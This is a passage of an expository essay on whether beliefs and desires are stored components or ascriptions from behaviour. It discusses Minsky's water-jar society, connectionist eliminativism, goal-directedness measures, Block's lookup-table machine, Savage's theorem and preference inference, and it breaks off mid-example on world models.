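The same three subagents are present in every row, and the answer changes without any of them learning anything new. Minsky has some evidence that real children are like this. According to *Reasoning About Amounts*, quite a few younger children say the amounts are the same if the experimenter pours the water behind a screen or only describes the pouring. On the three-subagent model, Tall and Thin then have nothing to respond to, so Confined determines the answer. Most adults also make the younger child's mistake of judging that the taller jar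 has more if they see only the final scene.

The younger child's belief "there is more water in the tall jar" is not stored in Tall, which contains only a general method for comparing heights, or in the order of priority, which contains nothing about water. The child's answer comes from Tall, its priority and the sight of the jar together, and none of these is the belief.

Fodor could accept nearly all of this. He could say that the child forms an inner sentence about the jar when she looks at it, and that Tall is part of the machinery that produces the sentence, like the rules built into a chess program. Minsky's example is compatible with this account, because it shows only that the child can make the judgement without having stored it beforehand, which most people who think beliefs are stored would accept.

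The belief that pouring water into another jar leaves its amount unchanged is more troublesome. The younger child relies on something like it when a screen hides the jars, and goes against it when she can see them. On the component view, she may well have the belief stored but not use it when Tall takes over, just as the office worker's wish for exercise played no part in her taking the stairs. Confined is separate from the other subagents, and it affects the answer on one occasion but not on the other. The water-jar society therefore has more in common with the component view than Minsky's general remarks about belief suggest. The difference is that Minsky thinks it doesn't matter whether we call Confined a belief, because everything that needs explaining depends on what it does and on which managers let it decide.

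Younger children might instead make the mistake because they take "more" to mean "higher". In *About Piaget's Experiments*, Minsky replies that most of them also reach for the taller, thinner jar of orange juice when nobody uses any words. That makes a purely verbal misunderstanding unlikely, though a child might also reach for a tall jar because it catches her eye.

### Mental components that need not be beliefs

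The computer scientist Jon Doyle wanted to compare several theories of this kind, but their inventors had stated them in incompatible terms. In *A Society of Mind* (1983), he described them all with a little set theory. Let D be the set of all components that could occur in a mind. A state of the mind, S, is a subset of D. Each subagent has its own part of D, and its state is whatever S contains from that part. In the water-jar society, S might contain one component from Tall's part of D and another from Confined's.

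Each component d also restricts which other components may occur with it. Doyle writes I(d) for the set of states that d permits. In the simplest societies, a state is admissible if every component in it permits it:

S is admissible if and only if S is in I(d) for every d in S

One useful kind of component is a conditional commitment, which requires that if the state has everything in a set A and nothing in a set B, it also has everything in a set C. For example, the manager Appearance could contain the commitment "if Tall's answer is present and Thin's is absent, include 'more'". If A and B are both empty, the component brings in everything in C whenever it occurs. Doyle notes that such a component corresponds roughly to one of Minsky's K-lines, which he calls "K-nodes".

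These definitions don't require a component to be true or false. Doyle says that subagents make "statements", but only for want of a better term, and he adds that they are statements only if the components' contents belong to a language, which he does not require. A component's content could also be a motor setting. In *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982), Doyle had already treated beliefs as one kind of constituent a mental state might have, along with others such as pains.

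Doyle's framework also allows an agent to store only part of its state. Suppose the delivery robot stores only two commitments, "unless the plan is to go left, plan to go right" and "unless the plan is to go right, plan to go left". Two full states fit these commitments, one with each plan. Doyle suggests that such an agent might choose between them at random each time it needs an answer. It could then judge how certain it is by asking itself the same question many times and counting the answers. If the commitments were about where the charger is, the robot would have something like a degree of belief about the charger's location without storing a number for it.

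This proves that a society can have precisely defined mental states whose components include no beliefs, but not that human minds are like that. If the contents are sentences of logic, the same definitions describe a reasoning program whose subagents are logical theories, and they would fit a mind of the kind Fodor describes equally well.

### Two networks that know about dogs and fish

Minsky's societies and Doyle's both have parts that can be told apart. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that some neural networks lack even these. They begin with three conditions that beliefs must meet according to common-sense psychology, the everyday understanding of minds that people use to explain each other.

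- Beliefs are *functionally discrete*, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator and nothing else.
- Beliefs are *semantically interpretable*, meaning that each has a content, and common-sense generalisations depend on it. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs play a *causal role* in producing other beliefs and behaviour. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler's story is a lie. Common sense assumes that there is normally an answer to which of them he inferred it from.

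Ramsey and colleagues then trained two small networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether sentences about animals were true. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight the property, so "dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "cats have fins". Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

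Network A has the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it carries that information alone. Many of its connections and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them helps encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs' fur played a causal role when the network classified "Cats have paws" as true.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way but with one more sentence, "fish have eggs". In a store of sentences, this would add one entry. Networks A and B instead differed in many places throughout, and none of these differences was the belief about fish eggs. They also denied that networks that encode the information that dogs have fur share any feature that the theory of networks can describe. We ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but to a network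 theorist the corresponding networks would be an unrelated collection. Fodor himself suggested putting the point this way.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks like these turn out to be the best psychological account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs *eliminativism*. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that these networks were the best account, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as one more reason to reject connectionism.

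### How good the argument from the networks is

Some critics objected that the networks are toys, and Dennett, among others, doubted that the approach would work for thousands of sentences. People can also learn where the car keys are from one remark, while a network like A needs retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these objections would only make the "if" part of their conditional false, not the conditional itself. They also denied that the networks merely memorised. Network A correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training data. This is awkward for anyone who distinguishes stored beliefs from implicit ones, because the network has no separate entry even for the sentences it was trained on.

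Other critics looked for the beliefs inside the network. One proposal identified the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives that sentence. But such a pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A better candidate is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same connections, so one cannot be active while another is idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

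This reply is less decisive than it looks, because Network A only judges the sentences it receives and never infers one from another. Clouseau's case needs a system that could reach the same conclusion from either of two premises, and such a network might have different inner activity depending on which premise it used. Networks A and B also do rather well on the test suggested by the example of Henry's car keys. Judged by the sentences in their training, they differ by exactly one belief, even though the numbers inside them differ everywhere.

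Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a trained network might encode beliefs separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, and yet an engineer who knows the system can erase that sentence and no other. They could not rule out a similar encoding in networks and admitted that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that it was likely. So their argument about a given network fails if somebody finds a separate encoding in it.

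Even if nobody found one, we might conclude that people had been wrong about what beliefs are like, not that there are none. Astronomers after Copernicus rejected much of what Ptolemy had said about the planets but still thought the planets existed. Chemists, however, decided that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly given off. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling such cases apart and called the decision a "judgment call". They thought beliefs in a distributed network would be too different from those of common sense to count as the same thing.

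That judgement depends on how much common-sense psychology implies about the inside of the head. Frances Egan notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that arguments for eliminativism depend on common-sense psychology being a theory, since only a theory can be replaced by a better one. People who say that Henry forgot where the keys were may be committed to little more than his looking in the wrong places and answering wrongly when asked. An interpretationist would accept that as enough, so Network A could believe that dogs have fur in whatever modest sense its answers support. The argument works best against Fodor, who requires separate inner causes.

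### What Minsky thought people mean by "know" and "believe"

Minsky's view is about mechanism and leaves open whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs to the whole mind. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a child can say she believes the tall jar holds more water, and correctly predict that she will choose it if she is thirsty. This ascription is compatible with everything Minsky says about Tall and Thin.

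Minsky is more sceptical of ascription than Dennett. In *Knowing*, he takes Jack's statement that Mary knows geometry to indicate that Jack would probably be satisfied with her answers to the questions he would think of asking. A mathematician would ask different questions and might well disagree. Minsky argues that the same holds when people describe themselves. The part of a person that claims to know geometry has little in common with the parts that do geometry, which probably cannot speak and have no thoughts about what the person knows. Minsky therefore puts more weight than Dennett on who is asking, though Jack's expectations about Mary's answers can still be right or wrong.

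*Knowing and Believing* warns against the "single-agent fallacy" of thinking that the "I" in "I believe" is one stable thing. An astronomer planning her morning treats the sun as something that rises, but at work she treats it as a body that the earth turns towards, depending on which of her agencies are in control. Minsky thought that beliefs seem more definite than this because a person has to commit herself when she speaks or acts, which means suppressing most of the agencies that would raise questions. Doyle describes a related suggestion, that attitudes change abruptly when a different subagent takes over as the mind's "spokesman", which would not require any change in the store of information.

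This complicates judging people, because morality and law distinguish a lie from a slip of memory by asking what the person genuinely believed. Minsky accepted that such distinctions matter but denied that some of a mind's thoughts are essentially more genuine than the rest. An interpretationist could agree with him about the mechanism and still hold that the astronomer believes the earth turns, because that belief explains much more of what she says and does.

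### Whether the theory predicts anything

Many readers have found the society view hard to test. Minsky presents it in fragments at several levels of detail, and Singh reports that despite the book's popularity, few people have tried to implement much of it. The theory can also be made to fit almost any result, because one can always add another manager to explain what a child does. For example, when an imagined critic asks what would happen if Appearance and History conflicted, Minsky replies that the child would be stuck unless the society had further levels and alternatives.

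Minsky defended this generality in his 1970s papers. He thought the overall organisation of a mind raised real questions that were not just matters of detail, and that detailed theories would leave out what mattered if machines built on them could not think. This is a fair defence of looking for better ideas, but it is not evidence for his own.

A better reply is that particular societies make predictions, even if the general theory makes few. The three-subagent model implies that a child who answers "more" while watching will tend to answer "the same" when a screen hides the jars. If the screen made no difference, that would be evidence against the model. *The Society-of-More* extends the model to an experiment in which Piaget spread out a row of eggs and asked whether there were now more eggs than egg cups. The eggs take up more space but also look more thinly spread, so the spatial subagents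 conflict and withdraw. If the child can count, a numerical subagent then decides. Otherwise, her answer depends on memories of what happened to the eggs. This implies, testably, that teaching a child to count should change her answer about the eggs only if her spatial subagents already cancel each other out. Minsky reports no such test, and he mostly fits his societies to results that psychologists already had.

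## Which systems qualify if ascription is enough

Ascribing beliefs to a whole system does not require finding them among its parts, so we can ascribe them to a child whose mind works like the water-jar society or to a network like the one trained on dogs and fish. Critics object that we could then ascribe them to almost anything. *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. We can coherently describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that could transmit current at will but does so only when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Nothing the switch does contradicts this description, so if a consistent ascription is enough for belief, light switches have beliefs.

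Shoham answered that the story "does not buy us anything", because we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler, mechanical description. *Agents as Intentional Systems* develops this into a test by defining an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description uses beliefs and desires. A computer can pass because, as McCarthy pointed out, ascribing beliefs to a program can help even someone who has its complete listing.

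But simplicity seems to depend on who describes the system. A small child who knows nothing about circuits might find it simpler to describe a switch as a cooperative agent. Researchers have since turned the test into calculations, which at least require observers to state their assumptions.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it.

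1. List the possible devices and work out how probable each makes the observed behaviour. The weighted average of these probabilities is D.
2. Do the same for the possible agents, to get A.
3. Start with even odds between the two kinds and apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Suppose the light switch has one description of each kind, and both fit every flick perfectly. The probability that the switch is an agent then depends only on the descriptions' weights. In one version of the method, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight. If the description in terms of belief and cooperation is ten bits longer than "current flows when the switch is down", A is 1,024 times smaller than D, and the probability that the switch is an agent stays at about 0.001 however many flicks we observe.

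Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ on the device explanation and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on the agent explanation:

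P(agent | path) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ / (1.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.999

The table gives the results for five paths. "Misfit" is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.001 |
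| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.999 |

These verdicts agree with common sense, but they depend on which explanations the observer includes. The only goals on the list were the balloons, so the observer could not conclude that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, though one might describe it that way. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The device explanation fit this path better, with a misfit of 64.49 against 92.14 for agents that keep a single goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent misfit fell to 30.30 and the verdict reversed.

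Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability of a system being an agent is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. An observer could reduce this dependence by including every device that a computer program could describe and weighting each by the length of its program. But one of these programs is an interpreter that works out the best actions for any goal it receives. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strongly any behaviour can support the agent explanation. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but if the time agents spend planning is not penalised too, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents less weight to compensate. This may produce sensible verdicts, but the observer is then choosing the weights partly because of the verdicts they produce.

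The method does not require an agent to plan or to store its goal. One example is a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

### How goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* instead of choosing between two explanations. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on.

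1. Propose a goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success at this goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. For the mouse, this is to go towards the cheese with some probability p, whichever side it is on. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids building in assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success.
3. Choose the p that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
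4. Measure how much better this predicts the mouse than a random guess does:

score = average of [ln(probability the model gives to the actual move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)]

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best p is 0.8 and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves.

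By this definition, a system indifferent to the proposed goal scores zero, as it should. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose actions cannot affect the goal. A mouse that always goes left also scores zero. Its moves are perfectly predictable, but it heads towards the cheese only half the time, so the best p is 0.5 and the proposed goal doesn't help predict them. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, because missing it every time is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

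The light switch also scores 0.69. Our wish for light or darkness replaces the cheese, current or no current replaces the mouse's two moves, and a working switch always does what we want. The score measures how much better the goal predicts behavior than chance does, but Shoham's complaint was that the goal predicts no better than a simple mechanism. The comparison between agents and devices therefore addresses this complaint more directly.

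When the observer has no particular goal in mind, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over every goal that could be defined on a chosen set of variables. If these include the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random can get the maximum score, because one possible goal is to do exactly what it does. This is a mathematical version of the objection that goals can be ascribed too easily. They avoid it by measuring goals over outcomes in the world, and they say it would not be very informative to ask how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. But an observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal is about may get a misleadingly low score.

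They also tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a cliff. When they widened the goal area from one square to as many as four, the score for the intended goal fell, even though the agent was still acting optimally. An easier goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The highest score over all goals stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if it wanted only those.

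The score also covers only situations the system actually gets into, so two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how behaviour changes when somebody intervenes in the system or its surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2023 for a yes-or-no definition of agency. They also hope to apply the measure to goals defined over a neural network's internal activity, in which case it would no longer be purely behavioural.

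### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is far harder to exclude than the light switch. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, perhaps basing the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them, and so on.

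Block's imagined machine can respond sensibly to anything a person might type, but it only matches strings. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and by intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all. He concluded that even a complete account of what a system does, and would do if people said other things to it, does not settle whether it thinks.

The comparison between agents and devices seems bound to count this machine as an agent, because describing it as a device would require the whole table, while describing Aunt Bertha's beliefs and wishes might take a few pages. The machine's replies also contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition. Block's machine produces its varied behavior with a simple search routine and an enormous memory, although Dennett had expected that no simple mechanism could behave in such varied ways.

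Even a short conversation needs an enormous table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of these strings are gibberish. Block also described a smaller version, a branching tree with one prepared reply to each thing a person might say, so only the person's words multiply the branches. If the person types half of the 100 words, the tree still needs about 50,000⁵⁰, or 10²³⁵, branches to cover every string. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes (cubes with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres), according to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013).

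### Whether the table is a counterexample

Many people first object that nobody could build a machine that passes the Turing test by memorizing conversations. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long such a machine could pass. It generously assumes that the machine stores one bit in every Planck volume and that English is predictable enough for each word to carry only about five bits of information. Each further word then multiplies the number of conversations by 32 rather than 50,000. At 200 words a minute, a memory the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds. The machine must also fetch its replies in time, and because no signal travels faster than light, this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre and a radius of one mile, the machine would last less than six seconds.

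This is a good reply for anyone who uses conversation as a practical test. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made a similar point about Alan Turing, who proposed the conversational test in 1950. They argued that the machine would be a problem for Turing only if he had meant to define thinking, which he had not. Interpretationists, however, do say what having a belief consists in. Block answers them that his machine only has to be logically possible. The laws that rule it out concern storage and the speed of light, not minds.

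One way of using the reply from physics requires conceding that inner organisation matters. Shieber argues that a conversational test can reveal the extra conditions that critics think intelligence requires. This treats conversation as evidence of something further, so anyone who accepts the argument gives up the claim that behaviour is all that counts. An interpretationist could avoid this concession by restricting her account to systems that could exist and declining to judge the table, but her account would then no longer cover every possible believer.

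Dennett conceded more in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block pointed out that this is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought it was badly formulated. If postponing the explosion is enough, some version of his machine might qualify for a conversation of ordinary length, but if a system must avoid it altogether, people might not qualify. Dennett's concession is real but small, because Block's example rules out only one way of producing behaviour. Block was happy to call Martians intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours. Someone can therefore exclude bare lookup without being committed to stored beliefs or a language of thought.

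Another reply is that the machine can converse only for as long as its table lasts. An observer who takes it for Aunt Bertha expects it to answer the next question after the hour is up, and it doesn't. An interpretationist can point to this failed prediction without mentioning the machine's insides. Block answers that the programmers could make the table long enough for a human lifetime, and that people also stop answering when they die. If his critic says that a person could have gone on with more time and memory, she is relying on a claim about how people's minds work, and so concedes that inner organisation matters.

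An interpretationist can also accept that the machine has beliefs simply because ascribing them predicts its replies, without committing herself to any view of its internal workings. McDermott defends the possibility differently. Suppose a computer program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to hold her side of an hour's conversation. It can pass through only finitely many states in that hour, so another program could in principle work out every state in advance and write them all down as a tree. McDermott regards the resulting table as the original program optimised for speed, with the same mental states but a shorter life. In his view, the table looks stupid because people think only about the small routine that searches it. He claims only that we cannot dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

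McDermott thinks a table that actors wrote line by line would merely transmit their thoughts, so he does not extend this defence to it. The condition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use to exclude puppets would also exclude this table. Block says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, so he does not think the table's origin is decisive.

McDermott also has to grant that inner organisation matters, because his argument relies on a match between the states of the table and those of a mind. That match is weaker than it first appears. If somebody tells the machine that Aunt Bertha's husband has gone out, it moves to a branch where the replies take that into account, much as a believer's would. But every later reply on that branch is a separate entry, so to make the machine treat him as home again, a technician would have to rewrite each one that depends on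 where he is. A program that stored the fact once would need only a single edit.

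## How far behaviour fixes what an agent believes and wants

Block's table and a program that models Aunt Bertha could hold the same conversation, so an observer cannot tell them apart by what they type. An interpretationist can accept this as long as the behaviour settles which beliefs and desires to ascribe. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proved several theorems about when it does, and the results depend heavily on what the observer may assume about the agent in advance.

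### Reading beliefs and desires off choices

In a 1926 essay, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to measure a person's beliefs and desires from her choices alone. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) treats the essay as an early and perhaps incomplete version of later theorems. Suppose an observer can offer Anna any prizes and gambles he likes and see which she prefers.

1. He looks for an event that doesn't matter to Anna in itself, such as a coin toss. She would rather have a bicycle than a book, but she is indifferent between "bicycle if heads, book if tails" and the reverse. She must therefore give heads a probability of 1/2.
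2. He uses the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a radio for certain and a coin toss between the bicycle and the book, the radio's utility lies halfway between theirs. With the book at 0 and the bicycle at 1, the radio is at 0.5, and further tosses divide the scale more finely.
3. He uses the utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between a prize worth 0.7 and a gamble that gives her the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't. The gamble is then worth 0.7 to her as well, so she gives rain a probability of 0.7.

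The American statistician Leonard Savage published a full theorem of this kind in 1954. It requires Anna's preferences to be consistent in the following ways.

- She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If two gambles have the same result in some event, changing that shared result does not change which of them she prefers.
- If she prefers the bicycle to the book, she does so whatever the weather.
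- Whether she would rather bet on rain or on a home win does not depend on the prize.
- She is not indifferent between everything.
- She can divide the possibilities so finely that changing the prize in one small part never reverses a definite preference.

The last condition presupposes infinitely many possible states of the world, as *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) points out. If Anna meets all six, there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

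EU(g) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(the prize that g gives in s)

According to Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits Anna's preferences. Only one utility function fits them too, except that its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If this result needed no qualification, it would strongly support the ascription view, since Anna's choices would determine both what she believes and what she wants.

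### Two people who make the same bets

The uniqueness claim depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose Anna thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, but money is worth twice as much to her on a wet day because she will need a taxi. Beth gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in all weathers. A bet pays x pounds if it rains and y pounds if it stays dry, and either number can be negative. Its value to each of them is:

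Anna: ½ × 2x + ½ × y = x + ½y

Beth: ⅔ × x + ⅓ × y = ⅔(x + ½y)

Beth's figure is always two thirds of Anna's, so they rank every bet in the same order. Both, for example, will accept a bet that wins them £1 if it rains and loses them up to £2 if it stays dry. An observer who applied Savage's method to Anna would wrongly conclude that she gives rain a probability of 2/3.

Watching Anna and Beth learn does not tell them apart either. If both hear a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, Bayes' rule raises Anna's probability of rain to 4/5 and Beth's to 8/9. Anna then weighs wet-day money against dry-day money in the ratio 4/5 × 2 to 1/5, and Beth in the ratio 8/9 to 1/9. Both ratios are 8 to 1.

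Anna's bets would also fit a 1/10 probability of rain if money were worth 18 times as much to her in the rain. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows more generally that any probabilities fit the same choices, as long as they don't rule out any state, because one can lower a state's probability and raise the value of its prizes to compensate.

To exclude this, Savage has to assume *state-independent utility*, meaning that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. His third condition is weaker, and Anna satisfies it because she prefers £10 to £5 in any weather, even though the weather changes how much better £10 is. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze worked out the difficulty in full in 1961, as did Robert Aumann later in an exchange with Savage. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assumption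 arbitrary and untestable.

Savage's theorem would no longer apply if we tried to fix the method by treating "£10 on a day when I need a taxi" as a different prize from "£10". The theorem needs every prize to be available in every state, and nobody can offer Anna the taxi-day prize on a dry day when she will be walking. Assuming that a prize is worth the same to an agent in every state is usually harmless for small sums of money. It is much less safe where the state changes what the agent needs, as illness does for people and a low battery does for robots.

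Suppose the delivery robot goes to charge at 40 per cent when its makers expected 20. It might believe the battery is likely to fail early, or it might treat a flat battery as a very serious loss. A technician needs to know which, because the first calls for a better gauge and the second for a change to the robot's goals. She can check the stored beliefs and goals in the list-based robot. If she has only the robot's choices, she can't find out from any number of further trials unless she assumes something about its values or its beliefs.

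We can ask people what they believe. Anna would say that the chance of rain was fifty-fifty, and an interpretationist can count her answer as part of the behaviour to explain. McCarthy's standards for a good ascription counted such answers, but only if the machine had no goal that involved lying. So Anna's answer helps only if the observer already has some idea of what she wants to achieve by giving it.

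### Wants and mistakes

Real agents, unlike Savage's, often choose against their own preferences. Behaviour fixes an agent's beliefs and desires even less when an observer has to work out both what the agent wants and how badly it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a *reward function*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's good sense and all its biases. An explanation of the agent pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if the planner, applied to that reward function, produces exactly what the agent does.

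Imagine a delivery robot whose whole policy takes three lines.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Battery low | Drive to the charger |
| Battery fine, parcel aboard | Drive to the parcel's room |
| Battery fine, no parcel | Wait at the post desk |

The observer knows all three lines for certain, so she can learn nothing more by watching. At least five explanations fit them.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
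|---|---|
| Parcels delivered and a charged battery | It does what best achieves this |
| Nothing | It follows the three lines regardless |
| To do whatever the three lines prescribe | It takes the action it likes best at that moment |
| Not to do what the three lines prescribe | It takes the action it likes least at that moment |
| Parcels undelivered and a flat battery | It does what best defeats this |

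Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, however strange, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is meets the requirement. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short extra instruction can compute the behaviour from any explanation, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table come very close to that minimum, because they consist of the three lines plus a brief addition such as "and wants nothing". The last adds only two reversals to the first,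 so it is almost as simple. Taking computing time into account does not remove the problem.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, take little code. The case also depends on a claim that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the shortest one. A sensible account of a human being has to include the exact size of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen influence the prices they name for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, which cultures disagree about and individuals change their minds about.

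That seems right for people but less clear for a robot with a plain goal. In a building with a thousand rooms, the shortest program that produces all the robot's moves may well be a route planner with a list of deliveries. Someone who claims the robot wants nothing could use the same program and add that claim at the end. The odd explanations would then be roughly as simple as the ordinary one. Dennett could accept this, since both programs contain the same pattern and the added claim predicts nothing. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, because the first and last explanations in the table call for opposite kinds of help.

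Armstrong and Mindermann infer from the theorem that people must interpret each other's behaviour using assumptions about rationality, since they often agree about what others want. A common example of these *normative assumptions* in computer science is noisy rationality, the assumption that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the agent. This rules out the reversed explanations, but it leads observers to misread anyone whose mistakes are systematic. An observer who assumed noisy rationality and knew nothing of the card test with the vowel and the 7 would have to conclude that most people do not want to find out whether the rule is true.

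Accepting this concedes little for Dennett, because the intentional stance already assumes rationality. But the theorem shows how much the ascriptions depend on that assumption. An instrumentalist who says that ascriptions only summarise behaviour has to explain why this summary is better than its reversal, which summarises the same behaviour equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's other suggestion is to look inside. Their example is Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with three kings and two tens. Only one possible pair of cards in his hand could beat hers, though he has been betting with great confidence. She matches his bet, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants his money, but perhaps she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. Two short programs would produce the same move:

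- The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half.
- The second estimates it from Bob's manner and matches the bet if the chance is below one half.

Anyone who read the code would know which Alice wanted money. In practice we would also watch her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would then be relying on our assumptions about rationality again. Their own proposal, to look at the code, works only if the variable called "cards" really tracks the cards, and variables in a brain or a neural network have no names.

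This is the best argument so far for taking inner states seriously, though it does not quite establish the component view. The two programs differ in what they compute and where the result goes, but an interpretationist who studies mechanisms may also take those differences into account. The argument does count against reading desires from behaviour alone.

### Extracting a world model by asking for things

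An observer can infer much more if she already knows the agent's goal and can count on its competence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that she can then work out how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions without looking at the surroundings. Here, a "world model" is a set of numbers that approximate the *transition probabilities*, which give, for every state s, action a and next state s′, the probability p that doing a in s leads to s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

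The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.2, it must have at least 80 per cent of the best possible agent's chance of success.

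Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the lift doors are to open when the robot presses the button. The true probability is 0.7.

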